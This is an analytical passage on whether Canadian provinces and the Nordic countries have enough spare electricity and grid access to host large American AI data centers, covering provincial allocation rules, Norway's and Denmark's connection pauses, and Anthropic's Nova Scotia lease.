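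NVE says the growth of Nordic wind power, alongside hydropower, reduces the risk that the region will run short of energy in winter. A country with plenty of both can offer firmer power than its wind farms could alone.

### Existing surplus and planned surplus

Governments that want data centers often count unbuilt power plants toward their surplus. Norway shows why this is risky. Since 2022, companies there have added only about 0.6 TWh of annual generation each year. At that rate, adding enough for one 1 GW data center would take almost 15 years. Most projects now seeking permission can't start producing until after 2030. NVE, Norway's energy directorate, expects output to grow substantially only toward 2035, mainly from offshore wind, and only if the government and developers make the necessary decisions now.

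Planned surplus has some value, since a developer can pay for new generation as part of a project, but it is a much weaker reason to go abroad than existing surplus. With existing surplus, the power plants are already running, which could save a company years. If somebody has to build the plants first, the ally offers much the same thing as Texas, and the company will want to know who can build faster.

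### When data centers cluster

A country can have enough electricity overall and still strain a regional grid if every company builds its data centers in the same region. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (April 2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues tried to forecast where that might happen by 2030.

Chen and colleagues collected company reports, policy documents and news articles about Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, predict where each company would expand, with favorable language about a region counting as evidence that the company would build there. The model also estimated the number of chips at each site, their power draw and how heavily the company would use them. The researchers ran three scenarios, in which the new AI load grew by 15, 25 or 35 percent a year. They divided each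 region's projected data center demand by its projected electricity generation to get a "Power Stress Index". They treat a result above 0.25 as moderate stress and one above 0.40 as high.

The six companies' electricity use rises from about 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. Fewer than ten regions account for nearly two thirds of the demand. Ireland's index is close to 0.5, Oregon's is above 0.25, and those of Virginia, Nebraska and Washington State are between 0.20 and 0.30. Texas, Japan and Australia are all below 0.10, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that these three places can absorb more demand.

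The general finding, that data centers cluster and that clusters strain local grids, is surely right. The individual scores are much less trustworthy because they rest on a small language model's guesses about corporate plans and on assumed growth rates. The Irish result also looks too high. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and Marciniak cites the Irish regulator's projection, based on contracts already signed, that they will use 31 percent by 2034.

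The low scores are a bigger problem for anyone choosing a host. The index divides by everything a region generates. Like the allied total, it doesn't deduct what existing users need or account for peak-hour demand or power line capacity. Under NVE's forecasts for 2030, Norway would score about 0.05, well within the range that Chen and colleagues consider safe. Yet NVE expects the national surplus to shrink to 4 TWh by then, and Statnett has already had to pause new reservations in the region with the cheapest power.

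## How Canada allocates power to AI data centers

Canada came first on Cohen's list of partners because it has land with power and network connections, but its federal government has very little electricity to allocate. The constitution gives the provinces control over power generation, and in many provinces a provincially owned utility runs most of the plants and the grid. An American company that wants a gigawatt in Canada therefore has to ask a province. In *Federal data centre framework sets right direction*, the Pembina Institute, a Canadian energy think tank, welcomed the national principles for data centers that Ottawa published in September 2026 but put the responsibility for results on the provinces.

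Canada also has little AI data center capacity. Boston Consulting Group estimates the total at 300 MW, less than a third of the capacity of a one-gigawatt campus, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026).

| Province | Main power source | How a large data center gets a connection | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Hydropower | Government approval from 5 MW up | Higher rate above 5 MW |
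| British Columbia | Hydropower | Competition for 400 MW over two years | Depends on the bid |
| Alberta | Natural gas | Limited grid allocation, with priority for projects that bring their own generation | Market price, plus a fee for large sites on the grid |
| Ontario | Nuclear | Energy minister's approval, with extra criteria above 50 MW | Above other large users, plus surcharges (proposed) |
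| New Brunswick | Nuclear, hydropower and fossil fuels | Provincial test, with legal changes pending | Terms meant to protect other customers |

### Quebec and British Columbia

Quebec gets nearly all of its electricity from hydropower, most of it from the provincially owned Hydro-Québec. Since 2023, new customers that want 5 MW or more have needed the government's approval, so even a data center one two-hundredth the size of a gigawatt campus requires a political decision. Quebec also charges data centers above 5 MW a higher rate, according to *Ontario launches data centre playbook*, a briefing by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

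Quebec probably has less spare power than its reputation suggests. It exports electricity to New York and New England, but Hydro-Québec's November 2023 action plan called for about 60 TWh of additional supply a year by 2035. Quebecers mostly heat their homes with electricity, as Norwegians do, so firm capacity is tightest on the coldest winter days.

British Columbia also depends on hydropower, and it makes data centers compete for a fixed amount of power. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*, the utility BC Hydro is offering 300 MW to AI projects and 100 MW to other data centers over two years. Every project of 10 MW or more must compete, including projects already in the interconnection queue unless they have reached a late stage, such as signing an agreement for the final engineering study. BC Hydro has no obligation to serve a queued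 project that loses.

The competition opened on 30 January 2026, and the Government of British Columbia (2026) expected to notify the winners that September. Developers bid a price, so outsiders can't look up what winners pay. The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the province also considers economic impact, data sovereignty and environmental performance. Energy minister Adrian Dix said that serving applicants first come, first served, without a plan, was "just chaos". He considered the 400 MW on offer generous because it's roughly 35 percent of the output of Site C, the province's newest large dam.

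All the winners together would get less than half the power that one gigawatt campus uses, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training. The next large block of supply will come too late for this decade's overflow. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has selected four wind projects with a combined capacity of 1,158 MW, which should start operating between 2032 and October 2033. If they average 40 percent of their maximum output, they will supply an average of about 460 MW, and homes, mines and factories will need some of that.

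### Alberta and its gas

Alberta generates most of its electricity from natural gas. Private companies own the plants and sell into a wholesale market, so a large customer pays a price that changes hourly unless it signs a contract with a generator. Alberta seems the easiest province for an American developer to understand, because its electricity market works rather like the one in Texas.

Alberta's grid has limited room for data centers. The Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the grid, allocated 1,200 MW to data center requests in the first, interim phase of its plan, according to the law firm BLG (2026). That would supply a single one-gigawatt campus, with 200 MW left over. For further projects, BLG describes an explicit preference for data centers that supply their own electricity or otherwise add new generation.

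Alberta turned this preference into law with Bill 8, introduced in November 2025. In *Powering new pathways for data centres* (2025), the provincial government promised priority and faster approval to data centers that bring their own generation. According to *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, the bill also lets the responsible minister sort data centers into classes, set the terms on which they connect, and regulate load shedding, which means cutting off customers to keep the rest of the grid running. A data center could therefore get its connection on condition that it loses power first in an emergency.

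Developers also have to show the AESO how quickly their demand will rise and how their equipment handles voltage, as Blakes' *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid* explains. The worry is that, unlike a steel mill, data centers can switch hundreds of megawatts of computers to backup power at once when the voltage dips briefly, suddenly leaving the grid operator with far more generation than demand.

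Bill 8 also pushes large projects toward gas, because its new fee on large data centers applies only to sites connected to the public grid. In *Statement from Stephen Legault*, Stephen Legault of the campaign group Environmental Defence calls this a loophole, since the biggest projects can avoid the fee by building their own gas plants. But the province openly wants them to do that, so it may be the purpose of the fee. Legault also objects that several projects have escaped full environmental reviews. The planned Wonder Valley campus avoided a provincial review, and Beacon's Heartland project got an exemption from the federal process. Developers would presumably see that as an advantage, though it could be lost if someone sues.

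Even Alberta has started to tighten its rules. In November 2026 it proposed a 600-meter buffer between data centers and homes and limits on building on farmland (Friesen 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*). Some projects already underway would get exceptions.

Alberta can plausibly host several gigawatts, but the electricity would come from plants that haven't been built yet, not from surplus power. A gas plant near Edmonton needs the same scarce turbines as one near Abilene. Alberta can offer gas, land and a government that wants the projects, which could matter a good deal if Texas and other states become harder to build in. A company that can already get gas and a permit in the United States gains little by building in Alberta instead.

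### Ontario raises the price

Nuclear plants supply more than half of Ontario's electricity, which suits a data center's constant load. But Syed (2026), in *Ontario’s big energy plans, explained*, reports that energy minister Stephen Lecce is planning for the province's demand to rise 90 percent by 2050, as the population grows and people switch to electric cars and heating. Ontario wants to build what it calls the world's largest nuclear station at Port Hope. Syed warns that households and businesses could end up paying for power plants they don't need if the new demand never arrives.

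By August 2026, developers had requested roughly 7,000 MW for data centers, according to CP24's *New data centres will pay all energy costs, get no cash incentives* (2026). A 2025 law lets Ontario's energy minister decide which large data centers get priority. In its draft playbook of August 2026, the Government of Ontario (2026) proposed also judging projects by their strategic value, particularly where they compete for scarce electricity. The criteria include economic development, data security, digital sovereignty and investment in the host community.

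In August, Ontario also proposed, separately from the playbook, a new electricity rate for new data centers above 1 MW. The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines' *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026) says the rate is meant to keep the sector's growth from raising existing customers' bills. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, existing data centers in a discount program for large users would have stayed in it.

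On 30 November Ontario went further, announcing legislation to create the new rate and apply it to every data center above 1 MW, including those already running (Freeman, 2026, *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more*). Data centers would pay more than households, small businesses and industries such as steel and car making. They would also pay surcharges for any new power plants and lines they require. Projects above 50 MW that applied on or after 3 June 2025 have to meet the playbook's criteria before they can connect.

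For a company that plans to spend billions on chips, the higher price probably matters less than the retroactive change, because a province that can change the rate for existing buildings can do so again. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, made the opposite case when New Brunswick and Alberta announced their rules. He told the Canadian Press that clear rules make a province more attractive, because without them the terms might change halfway through a project (*New Brunswick latest province with new rules for proposed data centre projects*, The Brandon Sun, 2026). That is reasonable, but between August and November, Ontario changed its terms for data centers that companies had already finished.

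The new rate may also discourage data centers from cutting their power use in the few hours a year when demand peaks, unless the province builds in a reward for doing so. Ontario's Industrial Conservation Initiative lowers large customers' bills if they cut back at those times, but McCarthy Tétrault notes that data centers in the new class would lose access to it.

Ontario still hopes to attract more than five large data centers by 2031, according to Barrie 360's *Ontario to charge data centres higher electricity rates* (2026). Approved projects can get help with permits, but no cash.

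### New Brunswick's five-point test

New Brunswick is a much smaller market. Its provincially owned utility, NB Power, confirmed to the Canadian Press that it had received ten applications from data centers by the autumn of 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *New Brunswick data centre debate highlights cross-country tension over AI facilities*, 2026). The utility put the total requested at 900 MW, and the energy minister put it at about 950 MW (EconoTimes, *New Brunswick Sets Power and Community Standards for Data Centers*, 2026).

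New Brunswick consulted the public on a data centre policy in September. According to Morgan's *Province seeks public input on creation of data centre policy*, the draft aimed to protect electricity customers, use resources responsibly, produce local economic benefits, protect the environment, and support Canada's data sovereignty and AI goals. The final policy followed on 19 November. *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test* (Kervin, 2026) reports that it covers new projects and those already under review. Projects must benefit the electricity system and its customers without making supply less reliable, and the province will reject those that fail.

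The test doesn't have full legal force yet because the government still has to amend its electricity law to establish its role in approving supply deals. Another planned amendment would let local governments assess whether a project suits their community and negotiate benefits from it. Nick Tsergas, who founded the campaign site StopTheDataCentre.ca, objected that the policy sets no limit on size and questioned whether local opposition could stop a project.

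The first large project to face it is a C$6 billion data center that Beacon wants to build in Saint John. Beacon plans to take 200 MW from the grid, and opponents also object to a 190 MW gas plant. In a letter to the premier, John Williamson, a Conservative member of the federal parliament, argues that NB Power doesn't have the capacity for the 200 MW and that local electricity rates would rise (Ridder (2026), *MP calls on New Brunswick to reject proposed AI data centre*). If he's right, New Brunswick can't host even 200 MW of data centers without new power plants.

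### Local opposition

Canadian opponents of data centers raise many of the same objections as American ones, including noise, pollution, water use and electricity bills, but they have fewer ways to block a project themselves. On 11 August 2026, Oakville, a town near Toronto, imposed a one-year pause, according to the law firm Wildeboer Dellelce (2026). Mississauga later passed one too. Demonstrators gathered outside Hamilton's city hall in July, but Hamilton's council declined to impose a pause, and so did Burlington's. Ontario's November plan requires developers to invest substantially in the communities that host them but gives those communities no veto.

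New Brunswick's government refused a data center moratorium in June while protesters rallied outside the legislature (NB Media Co-op, *Holt government refuses data centre moratorium as activists rally against Lorneville project*, 2026). Five months later, the same government published its test, which gave the opponents a good part of what they wanted even though they had lost the vote.

Provincial control can speed up a data center project or block it. An Ontario developer has to persuade one minister rather than win a vote in every town, which could make Canada faster than the American states where local bans are spreading. But one premier can close a whole province to a project. Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, rejected a hyperscale data center in 2026 because he saw "not much benefit to the economy" and a big threat to the environment. Manitoba runs mostly on hydropower, so it would look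 like an excellent host if judged only on clean electricity.

### What Ottawa can offer

Kinew announced his decision the same day the federal government launched its national AI strategy. Global News reports that the strategy promotes Canada's "physical advantages", including a cool climate that makes data centers cheaper to run. The timing shows the limits of Ottawa's role, since it can't make Manitoba connect the data centers it is trying to attract.

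The September principles were also mostly a statement of expectations. They call for data centers to protect electricity customers, limit their water use, show local benefits and add strategic value (Kervin, 2026, *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development*). AI minister Evan Solomon announced them with the Federation of Canadian Municipalities, whose president, Tim Tierney, said that local leaders needed clear information to judge proposals (Lexpert's *Canada establishes responsible data centre development principles* quotes both). Solomon told developers that "you must build for Canadians", according to HRD's *Ottawa announces Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles*, and hosting an American company's overflow does not quite fit that aim.

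In its November 2026 budget, the federal government promises to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW of "sovereign" computing, more than the 300 MW of AI capacity the whole country has now. It plans to use backstops (promises to cover some of a lender's or builder's losses) and offtake agreements (contracts to buy a data center's output in advance).

Scott says these tools are meant to help smaller Canadian companies compete for computing. A developer needs large customers to commit before lenders will finance construction. Demand is so high that the developer can choose among buyers, and it will usually prefer a rich foreign company to a Canadian start-up that may not exist in five years. The government would therefore group smaller companies together and guarantee payment for the computing they reserve. Sean Mullin, who helped design Canada's earlier C$2 billion computing program,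 said that 500 MW would be a lot today but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

Federal policy is thus partly a response to the hosting that American analysts recommend. When foreign AI companies lease capacity, less is left for Canadian start-ups, unless developers can add enough for both. Saskatchewan has gone further than the federal government, with an August 2026 policy that calls for data centers to be Canadian-owned and to supply their own power (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Bell, a Canadian telecommunications company that plans a 1.2 GW data center there, supports the policy. An American AI company couldn't own a data center under this policy, but it could perhaps still rent space in one that Bell owns.

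### Churchill Falls and Gull Island

Canada's best prospect of a much larger surplus is on the Churchill River in Labrador. In August 2026 the federal government committed C$10 billion to a C$70 billion program there. The government says the Churchill Falls and Gull Island projects would add 14,000 MW, along with new power lines across Labrador (Digital Journal, *Canada puts $10B behind landmark $70B electricity build*, 2026). The program would cost C$5 billion per gigawatt, including the lines.

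The memorandum that Quebec and Newfoundland and Labrador signed in December 2024 planned roughly 3,900 MW of new hydropower, including 2,250 MW at Gull Island. Adding the existing Churchill Falls station, at about 5,400 MW, brings the total to about 9,300 MW, well below the headline figure of 14,000 MW. The program has either grown a great deal since then or now includes other sources, such as wind farms.

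If all 14,000 MW were built and averaged 60 percent of maximum output, it would generate about 74 TWh a year. That is enough energy for eight 1 GW data centers and far more than any other project in Canada would generate.

But Quebec has the first claim on much of this power. Hydro-Québec has bought most of the output of Churchill Falls for half a century under a 1969 contract that many people in Newfoundland and Labrador regard as a swindle. The 2024 memorandum would replace that contract with one at a much higher price and leave more power for Newfoundland and Labrador, though most would still go to Quebec. Hydro-Québec wants 60 TWh by 2035, which could absorb nearly all of Quebec's share before any data centers connect.

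The timing is a bigger problem, because the memorandum put the new plants in the mid-2030s and large dams are often late. Muskrat Falls, the most recent dam on the same river, cost about twice its original estimate and opened years behind schedule. Churchill Falls could make Canada a serious host for AI data centers in the late 2030s, but the new plants would come too late for an overflow in 2028 or 2030.

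### Anthropic in Nova Scotia

In October 2026 Anthropic became one of the first American AI laboratories to lease a Canadian site directly. It signed a 20-year lease for a 95 MW data center that the energy company EverWind plans to build at Point Tupper, on Cape Breton Island in Nova Scotia. EverWind aims to open it in late 2027 and may expand it to 420 MW in 2028, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre*.

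The first phase would be 95 MW, less than a tenth of a gigawatt campus and smaller than the 147 MW that OpenAI first switched on in Abilene. The phase is equal to about 0.2 percent of the 50 GW that Anthropic thought the American AI sector would need by 2028. Anthropic says the site will run its Claude models for Canadian and global customers. This is inference, so the project provides little evidence about whether Canada could host frontier training.

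The 95 MW site may not be overflow in the strict sense either. Jacob Glick, who heads Anthropic's Canadian public policy, said the company wanted its infrastructure closer to the growing number of Canadians who use Claude. Companies like to tell host countries such things, but a site this size for nearby users would make sense even if Virginia had power to spare.

EverWind plans to spend more than C$8 billion on the campus and C$2 billion on wind farms. British Columbia expects its four wind projects to cost up to C$4.3 billion for 1,158 MW. At that price, C$2 billion would buy about 540 MW of turbines, which would supply about 215 MW if they averaged 40 percent of their maximum output. Over a year, that is more than twice what the first phase needs but only about half of what the expanded site would use. In a calm week, either version would still need the Nova Scotia grid, which burns some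 coal, or other backup. Anthropic has promised to pay for grid upgrades.

Private investors provide the money. Anthropic usually buys computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, but here it is renting space and power from the owner of the site. A 20-year commitment from a customer with billions in revenue gives the developer the security it needs to borrow, which a Canadian start-up can't offer.

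Local politicians disagree about the project. Premier Tim Houston has softened his earlier stance on data centers, according to Global News' *EverWind announces $10B investment in N.S. data centre campus, wind projects*. Provincial New Democratic Party leader Claudia Chender criticized the government for backing the project without consulting the public. She also asked how the government would enforce Anthropic's promises about grid costs and community funding. That seems a fair question, since the lease will outlast several governments.

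If EverWind meets its date, the first phase will open a little over a year after the announcement, about as fast as Abilene. It probably helps that the company already had the site. But Anthropic's ambitions in Canada are much larger. In August it was hiring someone to bring "gigawatts of compute online" in the country, and it advertised another job in Alberta. No province has that much spare grid capacity on offer, so Anthropic or its landlords would probably have to build most of the power plants themselves.

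## How much room the Nordic grids have

In November 2026 the grid operators of Norway and Denmark stopped offering capacity to new data centers, with a few exceptions in Norway. This removed much of the surplus power the Nordic countries could offer, since Norway alone accounted for 23 of the roughly 42 TWh the region exported in 2025. Sweden has the largest remaining surplus. Finland still connects new sites but runs short of power on its coldest days, and Iceland's power system is too small for a gigawatt campus.

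| Country | Electricity over a year | Grid access for a large new data center in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Surplus of 15 TWh in a normal year, falling to 4 TWh by 2030 | Paused until as late as August 2027, with exceptions |
| Sweden | Net exports of about 33 TWh in 2024 | Depends on the region |
| Finland | Usually small net imports | Possible, but planned projects far exceed the grid's room |
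| Denmark | Usually small net imports | None |
| Iceland | No links to other countries | Needs a supply contract from a system with little to spare |

### Why power is cheap in the north

Most Nordic electricity trades in a daily European auction that divides countries into price zones. Norway has five zones, Sweden has four, Denmark has two and Finland has one. Everyone in a zone faces the same wholesale price. Traders move power from a cheaper zone to a more expensive one until the prices match. If the lines between the zones fill first, the prices stay different.

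Suppose the power plants in a northern zone can produce 5 GW, people there use 3 GW, and the lines south can carry only 1 GW. That leaves 1 GW without a buyer, so sellers undercut one another and the northern price falls. Buyers in the south still need more power, and a gas plant or an import from Germany sets their price.

Northern Norway and northern Sweden have big rivers, wind farms and few people. The cities are in the south, along with most of the cables to the rest of Europe. Southern Sweden also lost nuclear capacity when the country closed six of its twelve reactors between 1999 and 2020. In 2024 wholesale power cost roughly twice as much in Sweden's southernmost zone as in the far north.

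A small data center can buy power at the low northern price, but a very large one would probably drive that price up. In the example, a 1 GW data center would use the whole stranded gigawatt, and the northern price would rise toward the southern one. Northern Norway's actual surplus is similar in size, at about 9 TWh a year, which would barely supply one 1 GW data center.

The price zones may also change. Statnett (2026), the Norwegian grid operator, is studying whether to split northern Norway in two, because a single price for the whole region doesn't show power plants and customers precisely where electricity is scarce. A company that chose a site for today's price could end up in a more expensive zone a few years later.

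### What the promoters claim

Advocates of Nordic hosting point to cold air, low prices, clean power and stable governments. In the Washington Examiner's *Why the Nordics are emerging as the world’s AI infrastructure superpower* (2026), Tor Langøy, chief executive of the data center developer Viking Digital, also cites subsea cables and a national electricity surplus. He sells data center space in Norway, but much of this is true. About 98 percent of Norway's electricity is renewable, and its government is among the least likely to seize an American company's chips.

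His figures for future demand are harder to accept. He expects Norwegian data centers to use 15 TWh a year by 2040, around 7 percent of national consumption, and writes that Norway can absorb this without destabilizing its energy system. If 15 TWh is 7 percent, total consumption would be about 214 TWh, over 50 TWh more than Norway's record output in 2025, and companies there have been adding only about 0.6 TWh a year. Even if only the percentage is wrong, 15 TWh is the country's entire surplus in a normal year.

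Cold air saves little money relative to a data center's total value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW American data center with a life cycle value (the sum of its future cash flows, discounted to today) of roughly $10 billion. In their model, efficiency losses from the climate reduce that value by about $60 million, and a six-month delay reduces it by almost six times as much.

The American Spectator's *Nordic Hydro Solves Europe’s Data Center Dilemma* claims that Viking's power is cheap enough to cut customers' costs per chip-hour by 20 percent. Cheaper electricity alone can't cut costs that much. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW data center spends about $53 million a year on power, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its revenue at nearly $200 million a month. Even free electricity would let the owner cut prices by only about 2 percent.

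The same article describes more than 1.8 GW of planned Viking capacity, including a site of over 950 MW that was supposed to come online in 2026. That site alone would have more capacity than all the data centers now on the Norwegian grid combined.

### Norway stops the queue

Until recently, Norway had one of the more welcoming systems in Europe for companies that had money and could wait. Grid companies must connect customers if this makes economic sense for society, and they can't favor one industry over another. The government told Craig (2026) that it had "no plans to move away" from neutrality. In June 2026, energy minister Terje Aasland also rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first (Solberg, 2026, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*).

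A large data center needs Statnett to reserve grid capacity and give technical approval for its equipment. On 9 November Statnett paused new reservations for data centers and stopped accepting most new applications for approval. It expects the pause to end by 1 August 2027.

Statnett halted new data center connections for technical reasons, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). Data centers can change their demand quickly, software controls much of that demand, and the equipment is sensitive to grid disturbances. Statnett wants rules on how fast a data center may raise or lower its consumption and when it may disconnect itself during a fault. Sites with approved equipment can still connect, and Statnett may accept some smaller projects and some that are about to open.

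The exceptions look fairly narrow. Of the 24 reservations due to take effect before 1 August 2027, only 6 could proceed as normal, according to Sævold's *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (2026). The pause also covers pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, the highest-voltage lines in the country, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). Gigawatt-scale campuses generally need such lines. Viking's 950 MW site relies on one, so it will also have to wait unless it already has approval.

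The size of the queue helps explain why Statnett wanted time. Evertiq gives these figures for data centers in November 2026:

| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Connected | 800 MW |
| Reserved | 4,200 MW |
| In the queue | 9,100 MW |
| Inquiries | 18,000 MW |

They total about 32 GW, more than Norway's record demand of just over 25 GW. Most of the inquiries will surely come to nothing. But the projects with reservations are further along, and would use about 37 TWh a year if companies built all of them and ran them at full power. NVE, the energy regulator, expects all Norwegian data centers to use about 8 TWh in 2030, so it must think companies will build slowly, use only part of their reservations, or drop many of the projects.

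### The far north depends on Sweden

Northern Norway already had a stricter pause, which Statnett introduced in April for the area north of the Svartisen glacier. In May the regulator asked how the pause fitted with the duty to connect customers. Statnett's June reply, *Svarbrev* (2026), confirms that new customers above 5 MW have to wait while planners study what the grid needs. Customers keep their existing reservations, which total about 1,150 MW. Statnett thinks some of the projects with reservations are unlikely to happen, especially the hydrogen and ammonia plants.

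Even a customer with a reservation may not get firm power. Statnett expects to rely heavily on conditional agreements, under which it can limit a customer's consumption, and on equipment that automatically cuts off selected customers after a fault. It also finds a growing chance that customers in the far north will have to use less power when there is little wind. An AI company could respond by moving some inference elsewhere for a few hours, though it would still be paying for the idle chips.

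New power lines alone wouldn't solve the problem, because they would have to connect to a region with surplus power. Helgeland, the region just south of Svartisen, has spare power today, but customers there have reserved about 1,000 MW and more are waiting. Central Norway, further south, already runs a deficit. Statnett concludes that the extra electricity would have to come mainly from northern Sweden, through new lines that need the Swedish authorities' agreement and could take a long time. It would much prefer new power plants in northern Norway.

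The regulator also received a forecast that queues for grid connections will become normal because Norway is so attractive to industries that use a lot of power. If the study finds no sensible way to serve everyone waiting in the north, Statnett may ask for an exemption from its duty to connect them.

### Norwegian politics

Norwegians care a great deal about electricity prices, and in January 2025 the governing coalition broke up over EU energy rules. Data centers are politically easy to attack because they use a lot of power and employ few people once built. Evertiq cites a Norwegian report that found that the industry provides relatively few permanent jobs and that about 90 percent of its capacity is foreign-owned.

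That second figure is a problem for the coalition proposal. American companies are the foreign owners Norwegian critics have in mind, and Norway has little obvious reason to give them scarce power just because Virginia is short of it.

Municipalities currently decide under ordinary planning law whether a data center can go ahead. In late 2025 a group of members of parliament proposed a national licensing system. According to the minister's letter in Stortinget's *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre*, they argued that nobody coordinates how many data centers Norway gets or where they go. The government is moving in that direction too. Digitalization minister Torgeir Micaelsen told Bloomberg in November that Norway wanted data centers but couldn't have all types, and the government would like to favor those that support digital infrastructure and Norway's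 own need for AI computing.

Aasland's neutrality may not last. Statnett already treats data centers differently from smelters in its pause, for technical reasons. If the government adds a test of social value, Norway's system will be close to Ontario's, and a company hosting overflow computing for American customers might do badly on that test.

### Denmark puts data centers last

Denmark spent more than a decade trying to attract data centers. B.T.'s *Danmark lokker datacentre til men nu skal nye bagerst i elkøen* (2026) describes how the state's investment office marketed the country to technology companies and brought in Apple, Facebook and Google. Henrik Hansen, who heads the Danish data center industry association, called it a little paradoxical that the government now wants to put new data centers at the back of the queue for electricity.

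In February 2026 the Danish Energy Agency concluded that grid companies could lawfully pause their handling of connection requests while they worked out common criteria for ranking them (Energistyrelsen, 2026). Energinet, Denmark's state-owned grid operator, temporarily paused new connections. In the summer the government proposed an emergency plan that ranks data centers last of four groups, behind households and green transition projects, according to Servola's *Denmark Puts Data Centers Last in New Grid Law* (2026). The new rules were due to take effect on 12 October (ServerNews, *Дания одобрила «чрезвычайный план» для электросетей*, 2026).

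*Energinet slår fast* (Børding, 2026) reports that on 30 November Energinet announced it had no room for any new data centers. It would have to expand the grid or find a quite different solution, and acting chief executive Søren Dupont Kristensen said he couldn't promise anything specific in the short term. He still argued that having data centers on Danish and European soil was becoming more important for "our independence", though that argument doesn't necessarily extend to hosting American overflow.

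New battery parks also cannot connect to the Danish grid for now (Green 2026, *Batteries and data centres shut out of Danish grid for now*). Batteries could eventually help data centers by storing wind power and releasing it when the wind is low, but they need grid capacity to charge. Battery projects already have grid connections or agreements for 1 GW. Another 15 wind and solar projects with on-site batteries have 0.6 GW of capacity for sending power to the grid and 0.4 GW for drawing from it.

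Data centers in Denmark have 2 GW of grid capacity connected or under contract. Only about 398 MW of data center capacity is installed and 208 MW is under construction, according to ChatAI's *Denmark Halts Data Center Growth as AI Power Demand Strains Energy Grid*. The figures may not be directly comparable, but about 1.4 GW of connection rights seems to belong to projects that nobody has started building. An American company that wants to be in Denmark before the 2030s should probably try to buy or rent one of those projects. If it can't, it may go elsewhere. Diana Hodnett, who handles public affairs for Google's data centers, warned that "you can only wait so long".

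The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists Denmark and Finland, along with Texas and Northern Virginia, as places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support, Asianet Newsable reports. The IEA doesn't expect all of these projects to be built. Still, two of the countries suggested as a way around American grid congestion have the same problem as Virginia, which is a bad sign for the proposal.

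### Sweden's surplus has many claimants

Sweden has the best electricity balance in the region. It has six nuclear reactors, hydropower on large northern rivers and a lot of wind power, and its net exports of about 33 TWh in 2024 could in principle supply almost four one-gigawatt campuses. Statnett expects Sweden's second most northerly zone to keep a surplus even after the demand growth that companies have planned there.

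Many others already count on northern Sweden's surplus. It supplies southern Sweden and exports to the continent, and Norwegian planners want it for Troms and Finnmark. Finland can draw on it too, and a new line has let it import about 800 MW more since late 2025. If a data center in Luleå used the power, each of these customers would have to find some elsewhere, so adding up separate "Nordic surpluses" can easily count the same Swedish hydropower twice.

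Heavy industry wants the power as well. Stegra is building a plant at Boden, in the far north, that will make steel with hydrogen instead of coal, and its planned hydrogen equipment alone would draw more than 700 MW. The company has had trouble financing the plant. Northvolt's battery factory in Skellefteå was also expected to use a lot of power, but Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025. Failures like that free up power for data centers. An AI company could also pay a high price for electricity much more easily than a steelmaker could, though a government that has promised green steel to its northern towns may not want the power to go to the highest bidder.

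Whether a data centre can connect to the Swedish grid depends mainly on the capacity of nearby lines. Developers apply to the regional network company or, for the very largest loads, to the national operator, Svenska kraftnät. Stockholm, Uppsala and Malmö have all had shortages of grid capacity since the late 2010s. The north has more spare grid capacity and lower electricity prices, but it is further from customers.

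Sweden no longer subsidizes data centers much. It used to charge them a sharply reduced electricity tax but ended that discount in July 2023.

### Finland is open but short at the peak

Finland has the strongest case for speed among the Nordic countries and ranks third of ten countries in the Carnegie model. Developers can often reuse industrial land that already has heavy power lines. Google, for example, put its Hamina data center in a former paper mill. Finland also has a single price zone, so a site near Helsinki pays the same wholesale electricity price as one in Lapland.

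Finland's weakness is firm power. It has plenty of wind and five reactors, and its wholesale price averaged under 5 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. But on 5 January, in severe cold, the price averaged about 89 cents. A data center with a fixed-price contract wouldn't have paid that, but somebody still had to supply the power, and Finland normally needs imports in such hours. Another gigawatt of constant demand would make it harder to meet demand in those hours.

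Finland has also moved to end its tax break for data centers. They paid an electricity tax of 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same as factories, and the government's 2026 budget proposed moving them to the ordinary rate of about 2.2 cents from July. For a 100 MW data center running all year, the increase would be about €19 million, which is under 1 percent of the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect from a data center of that size. The tax alone shouldn't drive away many AI companies, though it could matter to operators of ordinary data centers, whose margins are thinner.

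### Iceland is too small

Iceland gets practically all its electricity from rivers and underground heat, and it has the cold air that promoters like. But it generates only about 20 TWh a year, well over half of which goes to aluminum smelters. A 1 GW campus would use about 44 percent of the country's total generation.

No power cable connects Iceland to another country, so it can't import electricity in a dry year. When reservoirs ran low in the winters of 2021–22 and 2023–24, the national power company, Landsvirkjun, cut deliveries to large customers, including data centers. Its next big hydropower plant, Hvammur, would add only 95 MW. Iceland can host some inference and ordinary computing, but it can't take a significant share of a 20 or 30 GW overflow unless a smelter closes.

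### Narvik and the other AI sites

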